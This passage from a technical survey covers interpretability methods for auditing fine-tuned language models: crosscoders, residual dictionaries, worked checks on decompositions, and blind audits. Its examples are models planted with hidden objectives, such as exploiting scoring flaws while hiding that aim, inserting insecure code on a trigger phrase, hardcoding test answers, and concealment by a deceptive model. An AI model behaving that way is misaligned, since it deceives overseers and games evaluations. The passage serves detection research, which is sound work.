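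The crosscoder with the penalty, trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, found 3,176 atoms that appeared only in the chat model, but most of them failed the test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no penalty and instead keeps only the largest coefficients across a batch of inputs. This removes the tie, because a shared atom now uses one of the kept coefficients and a split pair uses two. Nearly all the chat-only atoms from this crosscoder passed. Earlier evidence favoured a penalty because it made an SAE's atoms more repeatable, so the better sparsity rule may depend on the purpose.

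Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the behavioural difference the atoms captured. They took the base model's activations, replaced the crosscoder's reconstruction of them with its reconstruction of the chat model's activations, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. This closed 59 percent of the gap in predictions over whole responses, and 78 percent over the first nine tokens they scored. But substituting only the chat model's residual, the part of its activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, closed slightly more of the gap over whole responses. At least as much of the difference was therefore in what the atoms missed, so even an accurate list of chat-only atoms can omit half of what changed.

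The study shows that the answer to one of the four questions is no, because with the penalty even a perfect optimum does not determine which atoms are new. BatchTopK fixes that ambiguity, but Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder still can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new places. Suppose the original model is polite only in formal letters, and fine-tuning makes it polite everywhere. The two models share each atom's coefficient, so the crosscoder may use one atom with a vector for each model on formal letters, and a second atom with a vector only for the fine-tuned model on all other text. The second atom would look new even though the original model already had the politeness direction.

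### Crosscoders for narrow changes

A crosscoder can miss changes narrower than those from chat training, because atoms that serve both models on most text reduce the reconstruction error more than an atom for a rare behaviour does. One remedy is to reserve part of the dictionary for each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this for two unrelated models, Qwen and Llama, and finds an atom in Qwen's part for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives and one in Llama's part for American exceptionalism. But every atom in a reserved part is exclusive by design, so a further test is needed to show that the other model lacks the concept.

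In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) reserve 80 percent of the atoms for differences and add a loss term for the error in reconstructing the shift, an error that only those atoms can reduce. They also train on responses that each model wrote, because that is where the models' behaviours differ. They tested the method on ten models with known narrow changes, such as a false belief about baking or a secret word. For each, they took the three atoms with the most unequal pairs of vectors and counted a success if the steered outputs and the most strongly activating texts both matched the known change. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, compared with six for a crosscoder with designated shared atoms and four or five for BatchTopK.

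To check for false positives, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. One copy accounted for between 0.492 and 0.506 of each atom's total vector length, so no atom looked new. This is an easy test, because identical models give a difference of zero on every matched input. A harder one would use a placebo like the one Ciaperoni and colleagues trained on good medical advice. A dictionary more than six times as large performed about equally well, as did one trained without the fine-tuning data. These results are more useful for the question of uniqueness, because they suggest that the method's success doesn't depend on one choice of dictionary, though dictionaries can have similar success rates without sharing the same atoms.

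Kassem and colleagues also added the atoms they found to the original models, which helps with the problem crosscoders leave open. For emergent misalignment, adding the atom made the original model misbehave too. The original model's later layers must already have responded to that direction, so fine-tuning had made an existing direction more active instead of creating the whole mechanism. The result was less specific for a model that had acquired a preference for cats by training on sequences of numbers. The texts that activated the atom most strongly contained cat words and similar numbers, but adding the atom to the original model made it mention dogs and dolphins as well as cats.

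## What an audit needs from a decomposition

Kassem and colleagues knew what their fine-tuned models had learned, so they could tell whether a few atoms pointed to the right change. An auditor usually doesn't know, and has to decide how much to conclude from the atoms. Three conclusions that look alike in a report need very different evidence:

- A component claim: the change has a component along this atom.
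- A composition claim: the change consists of these atoms.
- A safety claim: the change contains nothing harmful.

### What each claim requires

A component claim needs only the dot product of v with the atom, so, like a ranking by cosine, it doesn't require a unique code. But a change along one atom also has a component along similar atoms. Suppose fine-tuning changed only flattery, and the dictionary also has an atom for warmth whose cosine with flattery is 0.9. The component of v along warmth is then 90 percent of the length of v, even though the model didn't become warmer. Component claims are safer for ruling things out. If v is nearly perpendicular to a direction known to control refusal, that remains true whichever code is chosen, though refusal may also depend on other directions.

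A composition claim needs a support that is unique and stable. Suppose flattery and warmth fit v equally well and warmth is the true cause, but the auditor reports flattery. The developer removes flattering answers from the training data and retrains the model, but the behaviour stays the same because the warm answers are still there.

A safety claim needs all of this, plus a small residual and a dictionary with atoms for whatever the model learned. Suppose a model writes insecure code only when the prompt contains a certain phrase, and the phrase occurs in one of 1,000 test prompts. If the shift has length 10 on that prompt and length 1 on the rest, the rare shift contributes 0.01 to the mean shift v, or about 0.01 percent of v's squared length. A code that explains 99.9 percent of v could miss it. If the phrase occurs in none of the prompts, v doesn't include the rare shift, and even a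 perfect decomposition would look harmless.

### Seven checks on a worked example

The checks below follow from the theorems and experiments described so far, but they are not an established standard. The example is invented. A direction v has length one, and a search returns

v = 0.80 × flattery + 0.40 × formality + e

where the two atoms and the residual e are mutually perpendicular. The warmth atom has a cosine of 0.9 with flattery and 0.17 with the residual, and is perpendicular to formality.

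1. Resample the prompts, recompute v and search again. Suppose sampling noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 along every direction, so that in 768 dimensions a resampled direction has a cosine of about 0.96 with v. Warmth would then fit better than flattery in nearly one resample in five. It also matters which tokens go into the average. The forum post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* describes atoms that separate two kinds of answer from a deceptive model, but the difference disappears when the average covers whole conversations instead of the assistant's answers alone.

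2. Report the residual as a share of squared length. Here it is 20 percent. The equivalent cosine of 0.89 makes the same fit sound better.

3. Put the chosen atoms together with their closest rivals and compute the smallest singular value of that small matrix, which serves as σ in the earlier error bound, 2ε/σ. For flattery, formality and warmth, σ is 0.32, so two codes on these atoms that each leave up to 21 percent unexplained could differ by 2.9, more than three times the length of the code itself. The calculation is cheap because it covers one small set of atoms, much as Nelson and colleagues restrict their isometry condition to supports that actually occur.

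4. Find the cheapest substitute for each atom. Replacing flattery with warmth gives 0.80 × warmth + 0.40 × formality and raises the residual from 20 to only 20.6 percent. If the best substitute for formality has a cosine of 0.3 with it and doesn't overlap anything else in the code, that replacement adds 14.6 percentage points. The smaller term is therefore the more certain one here, although large terms are usually more reliable.

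5. Repeat the search with other solvers, and with dictionaries of other sizes and from other training seeds. Limited to two atoms, OMP picks flattery and formality, because v has a dot product of 0.800 with flattery and 0.796 with warmth. The lasso with λ = 0.1 instead divides the change between 0.39 of flattery and 0.35 of warmth. For retrained dictionaries, the auditor can report how often a close match to each atom appears in the new code.

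6. Decompose random directions of the same length. With 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the best two atoms explain about 3.5 percent of a direction drawn uniformly at random, compared with 80 percent of v. But that comparison is too easy, because activations vary far more along some directions than others, and dictionaries tend to have atoms there. If half the variance lay along one atom, that atom alone would explain about a third of an average random direction with matching covariance. To generate such directions, subtract v from each prompt pair's difference, flip the signs of the remainders at random, average them and rescale.

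7. Steer separately with the reconstruction, the residual and the rival reconstruction. If the residual changes the behaviour more than a random vector of its length does, the code has missed part of the cause. If both reconstructions work equally well, steering hasn't decided between flattery and warmth. That result is likely here, since the two reconstructions have a cosine of 0.92. Prompts that separate the concepts would help, such as a request for feedback on a bad poem, where a warm reply could still be honest.

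In this example, fitting all three atoms attributes 67 percent of the squared length to flattery and warmth together and 16 percent to formality, leaving 17 percent unexplained. The auditor should report this more defensible result instead of claiming that the change consists of flattery and formality. A safety claim would need still more evidence, because none of the seven checks can show that the prompts triggered every change.

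### Clean labels with mixed effects

Even a correct list of atoms with harmless labels may not describe the effects of a change. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with artificial sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. By standard correlational measures, most atoms responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many atoms. Predictions of a concept kept improving noticeably as atoms were added, up to at least ten.

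They then steered with the atom that most influenced each concept and used classifiers on the model's last layer to measure what changed. Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept by the sum of the changes in all unrelated ones. When concepts were only weakly correlated in the training data, the average score was between 0.25 and 0.33, so the unrelated changes added up to three to four times the intended one. The best atoms scored much higher, up to 1.21.

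The steering set an atom's coefficient to five times its maximum on the training data, and weaker steering might have fewer side effects. The test was also narrow, covering only four concepts in artificial sentences. But the result shows that an atom can respond to one concept and still affect several.

Mueller and colleagues also found that the effects of steering with two atoms at once were almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. They interpret this as evidence that the atoms act on separate subspaces, which they call disjointness. They distinguish this from independence, where each atom affects only its own concept. For example, suppose a later layer computes politeness as 2x + y, where x and y are the amounts of two perpendicular atoms. Adding one unit of x raises politeness by 2, one unit of y raises it by 1, and both together raise it by 3. The effects add exactly, even though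 both atoms change politeness, whatever their labels.

Low overlap between atoms therefore helps make a code unique without making the effects of its terms separate. Additivity is still useful for an audit. An auditor could measure how each atom in a code affects a list of harmful behaviours, multiply by the coefficients and add the results. If the total differed greatly from the effect of v itself, the residual or an interaction between atoms would have to account for the difference. Mueller and colleagues tested only pairs of atoms, so it is unclear whether additivity holds for codes with dozens of terms.

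### Reporting what lies outside the dictionary

A safety claim depends on what the dictionary lacks, which an ordinary list of atoms doesn't show. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, report this part separately. They train one dictionary of 65,536 atoms jointly on four language models, the reference panel, and label its atoms once. To audit a new model, they run the panel and the new model on the same text. The panel's activations determine the sparse code z(x), and only a new linear decoder D_new has to fit the new model:

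r(x) = a_new(x) − D_new z(x)

The residual r(x) is whatever the panel's code can't linearly predict in the new model. Wu and Che then train a second SAE on r(x), so that structure outside the panel gets its own atoms.

They tested the method by training Mistral and Qwen models to promote a fictional dessert, advocate Ptolemaic astronomy or insert praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the residual atoms by how much more active each atom was on transcripts showing the planted behaviour than on controls. An atom for the planted behaviour ranked first in every run. On the Mistral models, the best such atom ranked 12th on average with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a crosscoder. Subtracting a combination of the top six residual atoms during generation reduced the planted behaviour from 100 percent of answers to zero, but sometimes made the answers generic.

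The ranking used prompts already known to bring out the behaviour, so this wasn't a blind audit. The residual SAE also trained on a few hundred transcripts from the test, while its competitors trained on 400 million tokens, so the planted behaviour made up a far larger share of its training data than of theirs. The comparison shows that the whole procedure works well once someone has suspicious transcripts, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from separating the residual.

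A large residual is also typical for this method. On ordinary web text, the panel's code left 59 percent of the variance unexplained for Mistral and 73 percent for Qwen, averaged over dimensions. Most of that presumably reflects harmless differences between models. Conversely, anything that all the panel models share counts as normal, even if it is harmful. Qwen's residual contained atoms for justifying emergency powers and media suspensions, and suppressing them changed how the model framed political topics. But Wu and Che caution that a panel with models more like Qwen might have absorbed these atoms into the shared dictionary.

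It would make sense to include the original model in the panel for a fine-tuning audit. The residual would then be less likely to contain features the original model already had, so it would be closer to a record of what fine-tuning added. But an old feature that became more active on certain prompts could still appear in the residual as if it were new, as can also happen in a crosscoder.

### Blind audits with a known answer

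In a blind audit, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide this aim. Three of four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams had several tools, so this result alone doesn't show how much SAEs helped.

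In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers later gave the same task to an AI agent. The agent found the objective in 13 percent of runs, and in 42 percent when a further step combined findings from many parallel agents. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to its success. The researchers had used this task to develop the agent, so it might do worse on a new one.

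AuditBench is a broader test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An investigator agent examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58 percent when it also had the best additional tool, which generated varied text for the model to complete. SAEs helped little on any type of model. Their readings came from 50 generic prompts, which may not activate a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances.

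In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) got better results from SAEs when they told a small auditing model what kind of secret to look for, such as a word or the user's gender. The SAE readings raised the auditing model's success rate in most settings. As a control, they took the same readings from the model before fine-tuning, and these mostly didn't help. The useful signal therefore came from fine-tuning, not from the prompts or how they selected atoms.

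They also found that their earlier training data made the task too easy. They had trained the models for two of the three kinds of secret only on data related to the secret, which biased the models' activations towards it. As a result, methods that read activations were unrealistically good at finding a secret word. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat data. Successes on narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore overstate how well SAEs would work after ordinary training.

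Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviours that nobody had planted in models' answers to real prompts, then edited the prompts and measured what changed. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked a separate AI model to predict whether such edits would matter, with or without SAE readings of the original conversation.

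The readings didn't help with the 1,294 predictions about Gemma. They changed the score (the probability that a true claim gets a higher rating than a false one) by between −0.005 and +0.004, depending on the settings. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning makes a model represent concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt, and these are easy to notice. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, and a list of active atoms doesn't show which part of the prompt caused the behaviour.

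AuditBench, the secret-knowledge tests and this prediction task all used lists of atoms active in a single model. None of them decomposed a steering vector or a fine-tuning shift, so they measure how useful SAE readings are in general more than how useful a unique code is. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original should make unusual atoms easier to find, as the studies in the previous section suggest, but an auditor needs access to the original model to do this.

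### When a lead is enough

One reply to these worries is that an audit may need only a useful lead. If a decomposition suggests flattery, the auditor can write prompts that invite flattery and check whether the model flatters. That test provides the evidence, so the decomposition doesn't have to be unique. Several close alternatives might even be more useful than a single answer, since the auditor could test for both flattery and warmth.

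Leads of this kind have worked. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), an atom for "smile" was strongly active in a model trained to give hints about that word without saying it. Anthropic's auditing agent used interpretability tools to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. In AuditBench, the agent asked about AI policy after seeing SAE readings about AI governance and criticism of government. On one model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, these readings raised the agent's successes from one run in 16 to eight. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case because the tool made a difference, and several other tools did better on the same model, succeeding in 14 or 15 runs.

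A lead helps only if the auditor follows it up well. Another AuditBench model wrote code that hardcoded the answers to test cases, and its SAE readings included an atom for the input and output formats of programming problems. The agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code but never tested for hardcoding. A wrong lead can also mislead an audit, because Anthropic's agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses.

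Karvonen and colleagues doubt that interpretability tools are often needed to produce leads. They took four published cases in which a different tool, which describes activations in prose, had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In every case, both models included the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts. This suggests that choosing between hypotheses is often harder than producing them, and a unique decomposition would help most with choosing.

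However, someone had already noticed the strange behaviour in those four cases. An auditor of a fine-tuned model often doesn't know which behaviour to ask about, and Karvonen and colleagues accept that leads are valuable there. The reply is therefore convincing for audits that find something, because the auditor can test the finding directly. But it doesn't support a claim that the model is safe, because a decomposition that shows nothing suspicious gives the auditor nothing to test. That claim depends on how well the prompts, the dictionary and the other tests cover what the model might have learned.
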